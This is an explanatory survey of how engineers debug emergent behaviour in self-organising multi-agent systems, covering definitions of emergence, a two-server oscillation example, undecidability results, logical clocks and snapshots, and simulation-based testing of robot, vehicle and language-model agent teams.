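# Debugging emergent behaviour and organisational structure in self-organising multi-agent systems

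## What self-organising agent systems are, and what it means to debug one

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another. An agent here is a program, a robot or an AI model that chooses its own actions from what it can observe. Engineers use such systems for work that is too spread out or too changeable for one central program to direct. In many of them, the agents settle among themselves who does what, without a central or outside controller, and researchers call these systems self-organising. The group can behave in ways that no agent's code specifies. Some of this behaviour is the reason for building the system, but when it is unwanted, somebody has to find the cause, often in a system where every part works as its programmer intended.

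Search and rescue is a typical use of self-organising systems in robotics. Noël and Zambonelli (2015), in *Methodological Guidelines for Engineering Self-organization and Emergence*, describe a swarm of robots that explores an unknown area, looks for victims and secures them. Each victim needs several robots, and a robot can communicate only over a limited distance, so none has a view of the whole scene. A robot that sees a victim or unexplored space advertises it, others pass the message on, and each robot decides where to go next based on the messages it has received.

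Some designers of logistics systems have borrowed from ants. Ants leave scent on paths that lead to food, and the scent attracts other ants and fades when ants stop using the path. Gleizes and Picard's lecture slides, *Self-Organisation in Multi-Agent Systems*, list supply-network management and the coordination of unmanned vehicles among the applications of this approach. In a delivery fleet that worked this way, each vehicle's agent would use a shared map to mark the routes that worked well, and the other agents would favour those routes.

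The newest self-organising agent systems are teams of language models. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, early 2026) describes how 16 copies of one of Anthropic's models wrote a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code. No agent managed the others. Each claimed a task by writing a small file into a shared folder, did the work, merged it with the other agents' work and deleted the file. After nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000, the team had a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel.

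### Self-organisation and emergence

Authors often treat emergence and self-organisation as synonyms, partly because the two so often occur together. *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation* (De Wolf and Holvoet, 2005) distinguishes them. It defines a self-organising system as one that acquires structure, and maintains it as conditions change, without control from outside. The system may take in data from outside, but not instructions. For example, a computer self-organises if it configures itself for a newly plugged-in device, but not if its user has to install the drivers. Whether a system qualifies depends on where one draws its boundary. Carlini wrote the compiler team's prompt and tests and gave certain agents standing jobs, such as documentation. If the boundary excludes Carlini, the team organised only part of its own work.

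De Wolf and Holvoet call a pattern emergent when it is coherent at the level of the whole group, arises over time from interactions among the members, and is not represented in any single member. A standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. Gleizes and Picard give the rules: a dead cell with three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. From a suitable starting arrangement, a small shape called the glider travels across the grid, although no rule mentions shapes or movement. De Wolf and Holvoet add that the pattern is still implicit in the parts, provided one studies them in the context of the whole. Working out the pattern in advance is harder, and there are theoretical limits to how far anyone can do it.

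Self-organisation and emergence can each occur without the other. Suppose a group of agents elects a leader to hold the plan and direct the rest, and replaces it when a better candidate turns up. The group organises itself without outside interference, but its behaviour is not emergent because the leader's plan already specifies it. The same is true if every agent has a model of what the group is to achieve. De Wolf and Holvoet use a gas as an example of emergence without self-organisation. Its volume results from attraction and repulsion between particles and is not a property of any single particle, but a gas in a stationary state does not become more ordered over time.

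Not everyone accepts the gas as an example of emergence without self-organisation. Di Marzo Serugendo, Gleizes and Karageorgos (2005), in *Self-organization in multi-agent systems*, a survey in the *Knowledge Engineering Review*, agree that a system can organise itself under internal central control. They call this weak self-organisation and reserve "strong" for systems with no central control, internal or external. But they hold that emergence always implies self-organisation, since on their account an emergent phenomenon needs a continuing process, poised between order and disorder, to produce it. The recent preprint *Why Emergence and Self-Organization are Conceptually Simple, Common and Natural* (2025) leans the other way, arguing that any whole made by coupling parts has properties that the parts lack, which would include a machine assembled by an engineer.

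The example of the elected leader matters more for debugging than the example of the gas. When a leader holds a plan, the developer has to find out which agent was leading when things went wrong, and can then read its plan. Emergent behaviour has no such plan, so the developer has to explain it from the record of how the agents interacted.

### Organisational structure

Horling and Lesser (2005), in *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms*, define the organisation of a multi-agent system as the roles, relationships and authority structures that govern its behaviour. They add that every such system has an organisation, though it may be implicit and informal. To reconstruct it, one needs to know which agent holds which role, who assigns work to whom, which groups exist and which norms they follow. A norm is a rule of conduct that agents in a group follow or expect others to follow.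 Carlini designed the compiler team's norm of claiming a task before starting it, but norms can also develop through repeated interactions between agents. All of this can change during a run, so a description of the structure holds only for a given time.

A designer can set the structure beforehand or let it form as the system runs. *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems* (Abbas, Shaheen and Amin, 2015) makes this distinction for roles in particular. The compiler team used both approaches. Carlini assigned one agent to remove duplicate code and another to criticise the design, while the agents picked most of the individual tasks.

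In the contract net protocol, which dates from 1980, a hierarchy can form at run time from one small procedure. As Horling and Lesser describe it, an agent that receives a task either does it or looks for help, in which case it may split the task, announce the pieces to some of its peers, collect bids and award each piece to a bidder. Each winner faces the same choice and may contract out in turn, which produces a tree of contractors that nobody designed. The program code contains only the bidding procedure, so an operator would struggle to recover the tree without a record of the announcements, bids and awards. The procedure is also short-sighted, because a contractor may tie up the one agent that another contractor needs.

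Structures also differ in how long they last. PosoMAS's *Agent Organisation Design*, a guide for developers, contrasts a permanent hierarchy with a coalition that lasts only until its members reach a common goal.

Abbas and colleagues report that designers disagree about how much structure to specify in advance. Some program the individual agents and let the organisation follow, while others define roles, groups and norms first and fit the agents to them. Abbas and colleagues favour the second approach for large systems because, they argue, the first makes the whole system unpredictable. They base this mainly on the views of prominent researchers, one of whom, Gasser, concedes that there is hardly any real experience of building systems in which truly different agents work together. Starting from the organisation does help with debugging, because the designer can compare the running system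 with the roles and norms written down for it.

### What counts as a bug

The specification of an ordinary program defines the correct output for a given input. When the actual output differs, the programmer traces the execution back to the earliest point where it departs from the specification and changes the code there. In a self-organising system, the specification often covers the individual agents but not the group as a whole.

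Some of that gap is deliberate. Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues cite a definition on which a function is emergent only if the system's code does not depend on any knowledge of that function, so a programmer who follows it keeps the group's goal out of the agents. Noël and Zambonelli give a more practical reason. In the rescue example, nobody can specify for a single robot what efficient exploration by the whole swarm requires, because that depends on where the victims turn out to be. The robots should disperse if the victims are evenly spread, but many should go to any large clusters, so whether robots are right to gather in one corner depends on the map.

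Without a full specification, behaviour has to be judged in some other way. Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues cite a definition under which the system should perform an adequate function, "judged by a relevant user". That is workable, though users can disagree, and they may not know what they object to until they see it. In simulations, surprising behaviour may even be a genuine finding. *An exploration-based taxonomy for emergent behavior analysis in simulations* (2007) points out that researchers have to explain an emergent behaviour before they can tell whether it is valid or the result of an error in design or code.

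There is some doubt about whether "emergent" is the right word for such failures. Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, uses it for behaviour that is hard to predict from the components, and expects more of the unwanted sort as software becomes more complex and interconnected. Rushby, in *Emergent Misbehavior*, suspects that many of these failures are merely unexpected, but sees some use in treating them as a separate kind. We can leave that question open and define debugging as finding and removing the cause of behaviour that differs from what people wanted, whether or not they wrote down what they wanted beforehand. Monitoring means watching a running system for signs of such behaviour.

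The cause may be one faulty agent. One of Carlini's agents accidentally ran a command that killed the shell it was running in, which ended its loop. An agent's trace, the recorded sequence of its messages, actions and results, is enough to find a fault like this.

When the fault lies in how correct agents interact, there is no faulty agent to find. When the compiler team tried to compile the Linux kernel, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 agents didn't help. Carlini added a test that compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the team's own, which gave different agents different bugs to work on. The compiler also had interaction faults, with some pairs of files failing together but working separately.

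A group of agents can also function well but pursue something unwanted. Carlini warns that agents will work on whatever problem the tests pose, so a weak test sets the whole team to solving the wrong one. Better agents and smoother cooperation only help such a group pursue the unwanted result, so the goal or the test needs fixing. This became a practical concern in 2026, when investigators had to reconstruct what groups of agents had organised among themselves without anyone planning it.

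The boundaries between these cases are blurred. For example, an agent that overwrites another agent's fix could be called careless, and so a faulty member. Where people locate the fault depends partly on what they can change.

### Two servers and 100 agents

A group of agents can fail even when none of its members does. In a small example, 100 agents each send one job per round to one of two servers. They all use the server that had the shorter queue at the end of the last round, or the first server if there was a tie. Each server can handle 60 jobs a round, so together they can handle 120, more than the 100 that arrive.

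| Round | Queues the agents see (first, second) | All 100 jobs go to | Jobs handled (first, second) | Jobs left waiting (first, second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | first | 60, 0 | 40, 0 |
| 2 | 40, 0 | second | 40, 60 | 0, 40 |
| 3 | 0, 40 | first | 60, 40 | 40, 0 |
| 4 | 40, 0 | second | 40, 60 | 0, 40 |

An even split would leave no jobs waiting. Instead, 40 wait at the end of every round, and the agents keep swinging between the two servers for as long as the system runs. No individual log shows an error, because each agent read two accurate queue lengths and followed its rule, and each server handled as many jobs as it could. Searching for a single faulty agent would fail too. If one agent had used the second server in round 1, 39 jobs would have waited instead of 40, and clearing the queue would have required 40 agents to act differently. The swing is visible only when somebody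 compares the two queue lengths over several rounds.

Whether this behaviour is a bug depends on what the operator wanted. Every job finishes by the end of the round after it arrives, so an operator who promised customers that jobs would finish within two rounds has kept that promise. But if the operator wanted no job to wait while the other server had room, the system fails in every round.

*Efficiency through disinformation* (Metzler, Klein and Bar-Yam, 2003) studies a more realistic version, in which clients choose continuously between two servers using queue lengths that are out of date by a delay τ. Time is measured in units of one job's processing time. If A is the difference between the queues, then dA/dt = −2 sign(A(t − τ)). Clients keep joining the queue that was shorter τ ago, even after it has become the longer one, so A zigzags between −2τ and 2τ and repeats every 4τ. With a delay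 of 5, A goes from −10 to 10 and back in 20 units of time, and a simulation with 100 clients agreed. The number of clients does not affect the size of the swing, because most clients are waiting in a queue at any moment and only those whose jobs have finished choose again. In the round-based example, all 100 clients choose at once, so they all move together. Total output falls only when the delay is long enough for one server to run out of jobs.

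The damage can be hard to see in averages. *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation* (Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam, 2008) simulated 20 agents and two servers. With current information, a job took 160 time units on average, with a standard deviation of 4. When the information was 50 units old, the average was still 160 but the standard deviation was 7, so a monitor that tracked only the average would have missed the change. At a delay of 100 units, the average was 167 and the standard deviation was 8.

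Several changes would fix the problem in the example. If each agent tossed a coin and ignored the queues, either server would get more than 60 jobs in only about one round in 28. Mitzenmacher, in *How Useful is Old Information?*, analysed larger systems and found that sending every task to the apparently shortest queue can do very badly when the information is old, while picking two servers at random and using the less loaded one works well over a wide range of conditions. Fresher information would also help, but *Balanced allocation* (2026) notes that a program that spreads requests over servers around the world may have to work with stale data about them.

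Klein and colleagues object that redesigning the agents doesn't help in an open system, where other people own them. They instead changed the servers so that each refused requests with a probability proportional to its load, and refused agents tried the other server. At the longest delay, this brought the average back to 161, but the servers refused about a third of all requests.

To avoid that drawback when nothing was wrong, they had each server check its own recent usage for regular cycles and then compare it with the other server's. If both rise and fall together, demand is changing. If one rises as the other falls, old information is the likely cause. This worked in their simulations, which had only two servers and a detection threshold that they set by trial. The check also finds only the pattern they already knew to look for. It would miss a case where the agents settled on one server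 for good and left the other idle, because usage would not cycle.

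## What theory says about explaining a group from its members' rules

In the two-server example, a short equation derived from the agents' rule predicts the swing, so developers can foresee it without running the system. According to several theoretical arguments, no method can work out unwanted behaviour from the agents' code before deployment for every self-organising system. If these arguments are right, developers have to learn from watching the system run, which also has limits.

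### Behaviour that only a run reveals

The philosopher Mark Bedau gave the best-known account of the problem in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He considers a system made of parts, with a rule that governs how the state of each part changes. A state of the whole system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step. The external conditions are the starting state, anything that enters from outside and the result of every chance event. On this definition, the parts still determine the whole. The swing between the two servers is not weakly emergent, because one can derive it from the equation without simulation.

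Bedau's main example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells. Some patterns in it grow for ever, but the R pentomino, which starts as five live cells, does not. It throws off gliders and debris for 1,103 steps and then settles into a stable state that fits within 51 by 109 cells. Bedau writes that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find this out is to let the pattern run.

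Reportedly, nobody has found a shortcut for the R pentomino. For the Game of Life as a whole, there is a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every starting pattern, whether the grid will ever stabilise. Gliders, and the patterns that emit and destroy them, can act as logic gates, and with enough gates one can build a computer inside the grid that runs any program. The grid therefore inherits a limit that Alan Turing had proved for computers, that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever halt. It may still be possible to decide whether a particular pattern stabilises.

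*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection by Wilson and others that the definition of weak emergence describes what people can know about a system rather than the system itself. Bedau replies that even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps. The dispute matters little for debugging, because a developer who knows of no shortcut has to run the system whether or not one exists.

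More importantly, Bedau also points out that a simulation produces its result along with so much accidental detail that people may be unable to follow how it came about, and that this detail can hide a simpler explanation at the level of the group. A developer who reruns a failed system and sees it fail again has derived the failure in Bedau's sense, but may still not know why it happened.

### What no general method can decide

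Edmonds and Bryson (2004) argue in *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods* that no general method can prove that a system meets its formal specification. Some engineers hope to use such proofs to avoid surprises like these. Edmonds and Bryson's proof concerns the "checking problem", which is to determine, for any program and any formal specification, whether the program meets the specification.

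They start by numbering all possible programs and inputs. For each number n, a specification requires a table showing whether each program numbered up to n halts on each input numbered up to n. The table is finite and each entry is 0 or 1, so a correct table exists, even if nobody knows which one it is.

Suppose a universal checker existed. To find out whether program x halts on input y, one could set n to the larger of x and y, generate every table of that size and submit each to the checker until it approved one. The approved table would contain the answer. This would solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible, so no universal checker exists. A similar argument rules out a general method for turning specifications into programs. Both arguments assume a specification language that can express basic arithmetic, as almost any useful one can.

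To extend this from ordinary programs to agents, Edmonds and Bryson define a very simple kind of multi-agent system called GASP. Each agent has a fixed list of plans and a store that holds a whole number. At every step, all stores go up by one. Each agent then carries out its current plan, which may include giving units to other agents, and ends by testing whether some agent's store is empty. The result determines which plan it follows next.

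These agents can simulate any computer. Each one acts as a memory register, and one extra agent takes unwanted units. To add one to its register, an agent does nothing, because its store grows by one anyway. To keep the number unchanged, it gives one unit to the extra agent, and to subtract one, it gives two. The program branches by testing whether a store is empty. So no algorithm can decide, for every GASP system, whether a given agent will ever switch to a given plan.

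Edmonds and Bryson conclude too broadly that one cannot decide whether a GASP system belongs to any given set of such systems, unless the set is empty or contains them all. Rice's theorem, which they rely on, covers only what programs compute. The number of agents is part of how a system is written, so one can decide whether it has exactly ten by counting them.

The undecidability result rules out a single method that works for every system, but a developer may still be able to prove what a particular system will do. It also assumes unlimited storage. Real machines have finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through every state, though ten agents with one 32-bit number each have about 10<sup>96</sup> joint states. Programmers debug ordinary programs every day despite the same limit, so undecidability can't be what makes self-organising systems harder to debug than other software.

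The less formal half of the paper comes closer to an explanation. Edmonds and Bryson point out that modern systems interact with other systems that different people built for different and sometimes unknown purposes, so nobody has a complete description of the running code. People also adapt to a new system. If a bank introduces software to detect fraud, fraudsters change their methods and the original specification goes out of date. Wooldridge and Jennings had advised developers to keep systems manageable by using no more than ten agents and limiting their communication. Edmonds and Bryson reply that this excludes the messy settings where people will need such systems.

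### The micro-macro link

The micro-macro link is the relation between the rules that individual agents follow and the behaviour of the whole group. Jochen Fromm, a computer scientist at Kassel University, approaches the problem of explaining this link from a design perspective. In *Ten Questions about Emergence*, he calls a phenomenon emergent when people have a description of the local rules but still cannot describe the result completely.

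A companion paper, Fromm's *On Engineering and Emergence*, compares the problem to fractals, images that repeat at ever smaller scales. Drawing a fractal from its mathematical functions is easy, but finding the functions behind a given image is very hard. Similarly, running a simulation shows what group behaviour a set of rules produces, but there is no standard procedure for finding rules that produce a wanted behaviour.

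Fromm argues, roughly, that designing from the top down fails because the agents' interactions produce properties the designer did not foresee, and that building from the bottom up fails because there are far too many combinations of rules and starting conditions to try. Designers therefore have to repeatedly guess at some rules, predict what they will produce, run an experiment and revise the guess. Scientists do the same when they look for simple laws behind complicated phenomena, so Fromm concludes that the scientific method is the only general answer.

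This argument from analogy does not rule out other approaches. Fromm discusses evolutionary algorithms, which breed and select rules automatically, but notes that people often can't understand why the winning rules work. That is a serious drawback for anyone who later has to debug them. Fromm also acknowledges that the scientific method depends on creativity, that nobody can say how long it will take, and that there may be no solution to find.

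Debugging is easier than design in one respect, because the rules already exist and the developer has a failure to explain. But the developer still has to form a hypothesis about which interactions caused the failure and test it on further runs. Edmonds and Bryson suggest that developers build on each other's tests by publishing each piece of code with a list of testable claims about its behaviour, along with the range of conditions tested, the number of runs and the strength of the results. If a claim about the simulated servers had been tested only with information up to 50 time units old, someone who expected delays of 100 units would know that it did not cover their case.

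### Putting events in order

Testing hypotheses on a running system requires a reliable record of what happened, but in a distributed system even the order of events can be uncertain. This is because the system's separate processes communicate by messages that take time to arrive, and their clocks disagree.

Suppose that agent A assigns a task to agent B, and B accepts it. B's clock is five seconds slow.

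| Event | True time | Time in the agent's own log | Logical clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sends the assignment | 10:00:00 | 10:00:00 | 1 |
| B receives the assignment | 10:00:01 | 09:59:56 | 2 |
| B sends its acceptance | 10:00:02 | 09:59:57 | 3 |
| A receives the acceptance | 10:00:03 | 10:00:03 | 4 |

If an investigator merges the two logs and sorts the entries by time, B's acceptance appears three seconds before A's assignment. It looks as if B chose the task and A confirmed the choice, so an investigator who wanted to know which agent was directing the other would wrongly conclude that it was B.

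Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, showed how to order events without relying on physical clocks. One event happened before another if it came earlier in the same process, or if it was the sending of a message and the other was the receipt of that message. The relation is also transitive, so if a happened before b and b before c, then a happened before c. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other.

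The last column of the table shows Lamport's logical clocks, which are counters. Each process raises its counter between events and attaches the current value to every message. A process that receives a message moves its own counter past the attached value. This guarantees that if one event happened before another, the first has the lower number, however wrong the physical clocks are. An investigator can also recover the order from ordinary logs if they show which receipt belongs to which message.

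The guarantee does not work in reverse, so a lower number does not show that an event happened first. Suppose a third agent, C, starts the same task at 10:00:01 without having exchanged messages with the others. Its counter reads 1 and B's acceptance has the number 3, but the two events are concurrent. Lamport's method can still put all events in a single order by breaking ties arbitrarily, but other valid clocks would give a different order. Fidge warns in *Partial Orders for Parallel Debugging* that debuggers usually force events into one such order and can therefore miss timing errors. Here, a log viewer that listed C first would hide that B and C were racing for the same task.

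A system can also get the order of events wrong when one event influences another outside the recorded messages. In an example of Lamport's, somebody enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who enters a request on another. The system may put the friend's request first because it has no record of the call. The same can happen when agents influence each other through a shared file or a web page, unless somebody records who wrote and read it. Physical clocks can give the correct order if their error is smaller than the time between the events.

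### Recording the whole system without disturbing it

An investigator may also want to know the state of the whole system at one moment, such as which agent holds which task. Without a shared clock, the agents cannot all record their states at the same instant. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) illustrates the errors this can cause, using two processes that pass a single token back and forth. If one process records its state while it holds the token, and the channel between them is recorded later, while the token is in transit, the combined record shows two tokens. With different timing, it shows none. Similarly, when one agent hands a task to another, the record could show two owners or none.

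Their solution uses messages called markers. After a process records its state, it sends a marker on each outgoing channel before sending any other messages. When a process receives its first marker, it records its state if it has not yet done so, and records the channel the marker arrived on as empty. For each other incoming channel, it records the messages that arrive after it records its state and before that channel's marker arrives. The method assumes that every message arrives and that messages on each channel arrive in the order they were sent.

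The resulting snapshot is consistent, so it would never show two tokens. However, the system may never have been in the recorded state. Chandy and Lamport prove only that the system could have reached that state from the one in which recording began, and then gone on to the one in which recording ended. This is enough to detect stable properties, which remain true once they become true, such as a deadlock in which every process is waiting for another. Leadership and group membership can change at any time, so a snapshot may show a combination of roles that never existed. To trace such changes, an investigator needs the ordered record of events. Even then, Tarafdar and Garg note in *Debugging in a Distributed World*, observation involves the "predicate detection problem" of working out whether some condition on the whole system held during the run.

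Recording can also change the behaviour under investigation. Many faults in systems with several processes appear only when events happen in a rare order, and extra work such as writing a log alters the timing. Silva describes how attempts to learn more about such a bug can make it harder to catch, which programmers call the probe effect. Silva also cites a study in which programmers spent most of the repair time reproducing the bug. Ronsse and De Bosschere, in *Non-intrusive on-the-fly data race detection using execution replay*, avoid the probe effect with recording that adds so little overhead that it can stay on permanently, so developers observe the same system that everybody uses.

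The probe effect on timing is probably smaller for language-model agents, since writing a log entry takes far less time than generating a reply. But logging could also change these agents' behaviour if they read the logs. The compiler team described earlier coordinated through a shared folder, and its agents might have used any logs stored there.

### Which agents determine an outcome

With a reliable record and known rules, one can ask which agents were responsible for a result. Luo, Liao and Meyer (2021) formalise this question in *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Agents' Independence in Self-organizing Multi-agent Systems*. In their model, each agent has a local rule that specifies which agents it consults in a given state and what it does with their answers.

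A coalition, meaning any set of agents, is semantically independent with respect to an outcome if its members bring that outcome about by following their rules, whatever the other agents do. It is structurally independent if its members never take input from agents outside it. The smallest coalition that satisfies both conditions has "full contribution" to the outcome. Both conditions are needed because an agent could secure an outcome alone but choose its action using information from another agent. A developer who wanted to change that behaviour would have to look at both agents.

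Luo and colleagues illustrate this with two trains that approach a single-track tunnel from opposite ends. The trains compare how urgent their journeys are, and the more urgent train goes first, with train 1 going first in a tie. Neither train can ensure a safe passage alone, and each needs information from the other, so only the pair has full contribution. If train 1's rule is changed so that it goes first only when strictly more urgent, both trains wait forever in a tie. Each rule looks sensible by itself, and the fault appears only when one considers them together.

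The paper also claims, incorrectly, that two different coalitions that share a member can't both have full contribution to the same outcome. Suppose that three agents vote, two votes decide the matter, and each agent's rule is to vote yes without consulting anybody. Any two of them guarantee a yes and no single agent does, so all three pairs have full contribution, and each pair shares a member with each of the others. The proof wrongly assumes that if two coalitions can each ensure an outcome, the members they share can ensure it too. In debugging, then, more than one group may count as the cause of a failure. In the first round of the two-server example, any 61 of the 100 agents were enough to create a queue.

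Checking for full contribution also takes a lot of computation. The running time grows with the square of the number of system states, and it doubles with each agent added to the coalition because the method has to examine every smaller coalition inside it. Luo and colleagues propose reducing this work by graphing which agents take input from which others and dividing the system into layers.

### Agents whose rules nobody wrote

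All of these arguments work with a rule that somebody can write down. A cell in the Game of Life has a rule for birth and death, a GASP agent has plans, and a train has a formula for when to go. An agent built on a language model has a prompt, but the prompt only describes what the developer wants. The agent's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set in training, which the model uses to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. The software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities.

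Strictly speaking, this is still a rule, and Bedau's definition still applies because the results of chance events count as external conditions. But to derive a run, a developer would need the model's weights and every random choice. Developers who rent a model from another company usually have neither. They can instead record each agent's outputs, which is enough to reconstruct what happened. But these records don't show what an agent would have done if it had received a different message, which developers need to know to identify a cause.

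The method of Luo and colleagues also starts from information that may be missing for language-model agents. Their model is deterministic and takes as given whom each agent consults, but a language-model agent may decide this during the run. An investigator can then draw the graph of who took input from whom only afterwards, from the messages, and another run may produce a different graph.

Small error rates also add up. If 16 agents each made 50 decisions and followed a norm 99% of the time, they would violate it about eight times on average. If the errors were independent, about 1 run in 3,000 would have no violations. But copies of the same model may well make the same mistakes in the same situations. Their errors would then cluster, making the group even harder to predict from tests of a single agent.

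### How far the results reach

Undecidability is a worst-case result. It shows that any given checker will fail on some systems, but not that these include the systems people build. Fromm estimates that only about 2–5% of the 256 simplest one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life behave in complex ways. This is weak evidence that practical systems avoid the problem, since engineers don't pick rules at random and may choose complex ones because they are useful.

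Proofs about particular systems are better support. Suppose robots stand in a line and, in every round, each robot copies the heading of the robot in front, while the first robot keeps its own. After one round the second robot has the first one's heading, and after two rounds the third has it. A line of n robots must therefore agree after at most n − 1 rounds, whatever headings they started with. Systems that return to correct behaviour from any starting state are called self-stabilising. The proof here needs no simulation and holds for any number of robots, but it assumes that they copy without error. If each copy went wrong 1% of the time, the line would keep falling out of agreement. The proof also doesn't show that the shared heading is correct, since the other robots will end up with the first one's heading even if it is wrong.

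Other systems are unpredictable in detail but have stable statistics. If the agents in the two-server example tossed coins, nobody could predict which server a given job would go to, but elementary probability would give the frequency of overloads. Fromm similarly says that developers of complex systems may be able to predict which roles and patterns will appear, but not when or where. Bedau notes that even in the Game of Life, one can measure how often a random starting pattern soon produces a glider and state the result as a law.

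But that law comes from watching many runs, and nobody derived it from the rules. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, found the same contrast in the Game of Life. Simple models of the whole grid predicted its behaviour well once fitted to simulation data, whereas a model built up from the rules for single cells failed. An operator can monitor a system with statistics of this kind and raise an alarm when it departs from its usual pattern, but they are less useful for debugging because the departure does not reveal which interactions caused it.

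The reply is therefore convincing for systems with simple, fixed rules, a known set of members and a goal that can be stated precisely. Teams of language models rarely meet these conditions. Their operators can still collect statistics, but these may stop being valid when the model, prompts or tasks change.

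## Simulation and test studies of designed self-organising systems

When developers can't derive a group's behaviour from its members' rules, they can simulate the system and experiment on it. They can start the simulation in any state, repeat a run exactly by reusing the same random numbers, and then change one setting to see its effect. Experiments with a warehouse full of real vehicles would be slow and expensive, and no run could be repeated exactly. Engineers have used simulation to predict how a group will behave, choose its rules and find the causes of particular failures.

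### Predicting where a group is heading

Automated guided vehicles are driverless vehicles that carry goods around factories and warehouses. De Wolf, Holvoet and Samaey (2006) write in *Development of Self-organising Emergent Applications with Simulation-Based Numerical Analysis* that industry will not consider letting such vehicles organise themselves without guarantees about the behaviour of the whole fleet. Formal proof is rarely feasible, and watching a few simulations proves little, so they propose a method between the two, in which a numerical algorithm steers the simulation.

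The developer begins by choosing a few variables that describe the whole group, such as the number of loads waiting for collection. The algorithm sets a starting value for each variable, and the software creates a detailed simulation that matches those values, giving every vehicle a position and a task. Many arrangements of vehicles match the same values, so developers usually simulate several and average the results. Each simulation runs just long enough to show how fast the variables are rising or falling. The algorithm uses these trends to set the starting values for the next short run.

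Suppose the number of waiting loads falls by 2 a minute when it is 40 and by 1 a minute when it is 30. A straight line through these two points reaches zero change at 20 loads, so the algorithm starts the next burst there to check that the queue holds steady. If the line is right, an ordinary simulation starting from 40 loads would need about half an hour of simulated time to get within one load of 20.

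The prediction depends on which variables the developer tracks. With 30 loads waiting, the queue may shrink if the vehicles are spread across the warehouse and grow if they are jammed in one aisle. A developer who tracked only queue length would average the two situations and predict a trend that fits neither.

De Wolf, Holvoet and Samaey conclude that their method is more feasible than formal proof and more reliable than simply observing simulations. They suggest that engineers use the results to revise the design and then analyse it again. "Guarantee" is a strong word for the results, since the evidence is still a sample of simulated runs. The analysis also doesn't explain the trend. It might show that the queue settles at 20 loads, but the developer would still have to work out which of the vehicles' rules keeps it there. Mathematicians call such methods "equation-free" because they need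 no equation for the group-level variables. *Equation-free analysis of agent-based models and systematic parameter determination* reports that these methods have seen limited practical use, partly because applying them adds overhead.

### Choosing rules by simulation

Simulation can also help before the real system is written. Gardelli, Viroli and colleagues (2008), in *Designing self-organising environments with agents and artefacts*, observe that self-organising systems cope well with outside disturbances but are sensitive to their internal parameters. They therefore recommend that designers first build an abstract model, simulate it and tune it until the group behaves as required.

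Gardelli and colleagues use collective sorting as their case study, an idea borrowed from ants that sort their brood into piles. In the software version, records of different kinds lie scattered over several shared stores. Background agents move the records around until similar ones are together, while the agents that use the stores see only the stores. The researchers tried to improve how well this process converges to full sorting.

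In a simplified version, a sorting agent moves a record only to a store that already holds more records of that kind. If two stores hold 50 red records each, no agent will move any of them, and sorting stops before it is finished. Occasional random moves would break the tie, but if they are too frequent, records will leave a sorted store as fast as others arrive. The frequency therefore needs tuning, and a designer can find a suitable value by simulating several.

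Gardelli and colleagues also want guarantees, but they note that automatic verification soon becomes intractable when a model involves chance. Gardelli's thesis, *Engineering Self-organising Systems with the Multi-Agent Paradigm*, nevertheless adds a stage of formal verification to the cycle. Ferreira Schut and Schut (2009) formally verify the behaviour of individual agents and test the whole system by simulation, because formal methods suit small systems and simulation can handle very large ones. This leaves the interactions between agents unproven, although a fault in such interactions caused the swing between the two servers.

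### Testing the agents and the group separately

Nascimento, Lucena and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Self-Organizing Multiagent Systems*, write local tests for individual agents and global tests for the group. They tried this on a simulated neighbourhood with smart street lights. Each light has a brightness sensor, a motion sensor, a wireless link and a small neural network that controls when the light switches on and what it signals to other lights. An observer agent improves the networks with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the settings that score best and generates new ones from them. The score rises with the number of people who finish their routes and falls with journey time and energy use.

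The global test requires that energy use stay below 70% and that everybody finish their route. The local tests check smaller tasks, such as reading a sensor. Every agent publishes labelled log entries, and the developer lists the entries expected for each task, in order. For switching on a light, the agent should log that it received the command, that it switched on and that its sensor detected light. If an expected entry doesn't arrive in time, the test fails and reports where the sequence stopped.

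To try the tests, Nascimento and colleagues inserted a fault that made some lights go dark. The local test reached "switched on" but not "detected light". The global test also failed, because simulated people can't walk in complete darkness and some never finished their routes. Without the fault, everyone finished and energy use was about 22%. The tests can therefore connect a group failure to one agent, but Nascimento and colleagues already knew the fault and had a test for it. They don't report how many unknown faults the tests would find.

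They are also wrong to claim that passing the global tests shows that the basic local functions work. People are blocked only where it is completely dark, so a broken light next to a working one might leave every route passable. Nor does passing local tests show that the whole system works, since all 100 agents in the two-server example would pass any test of whether they followed their rule. Developers need to run both kinds of test, whatever the result of either.

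The log viewer sorts entries from all agents by timestamp. This could put events in the wrong order with physical street lights, because their clocks may not be synchronised.

This kind of test can only check for sequences that somebody has written down. Goller (2024) instead looks for unusual self-adaptation in test scenarios, focusing on the events that lead to it. The work also extends the framework to help with root cause analysis. Unusual behaviour isn't always wrong, so a developer still has to judge each case.

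### Finding the cause of a collision

Drone swarms can crash even when each drone follows its program correctly, because the settings don't suit the situation. Jung, Ahad and colleagues (2021) built Swarmbug, a tool that looks for the cause of such a crash and proposes new settings.

In their main example, a leader drone and three followers fly in a diamond formation. A moving obstacle approaches follower 1, which dodges towards follower 3. The obstacle then approaches follower 3. Follower 3's program adds up several pushes, some away from the obstacle and the two nearby drones and one towards its place in the formation. These pushes nearly cancel out, so follower 3 barely moves and the obstacle hits it.

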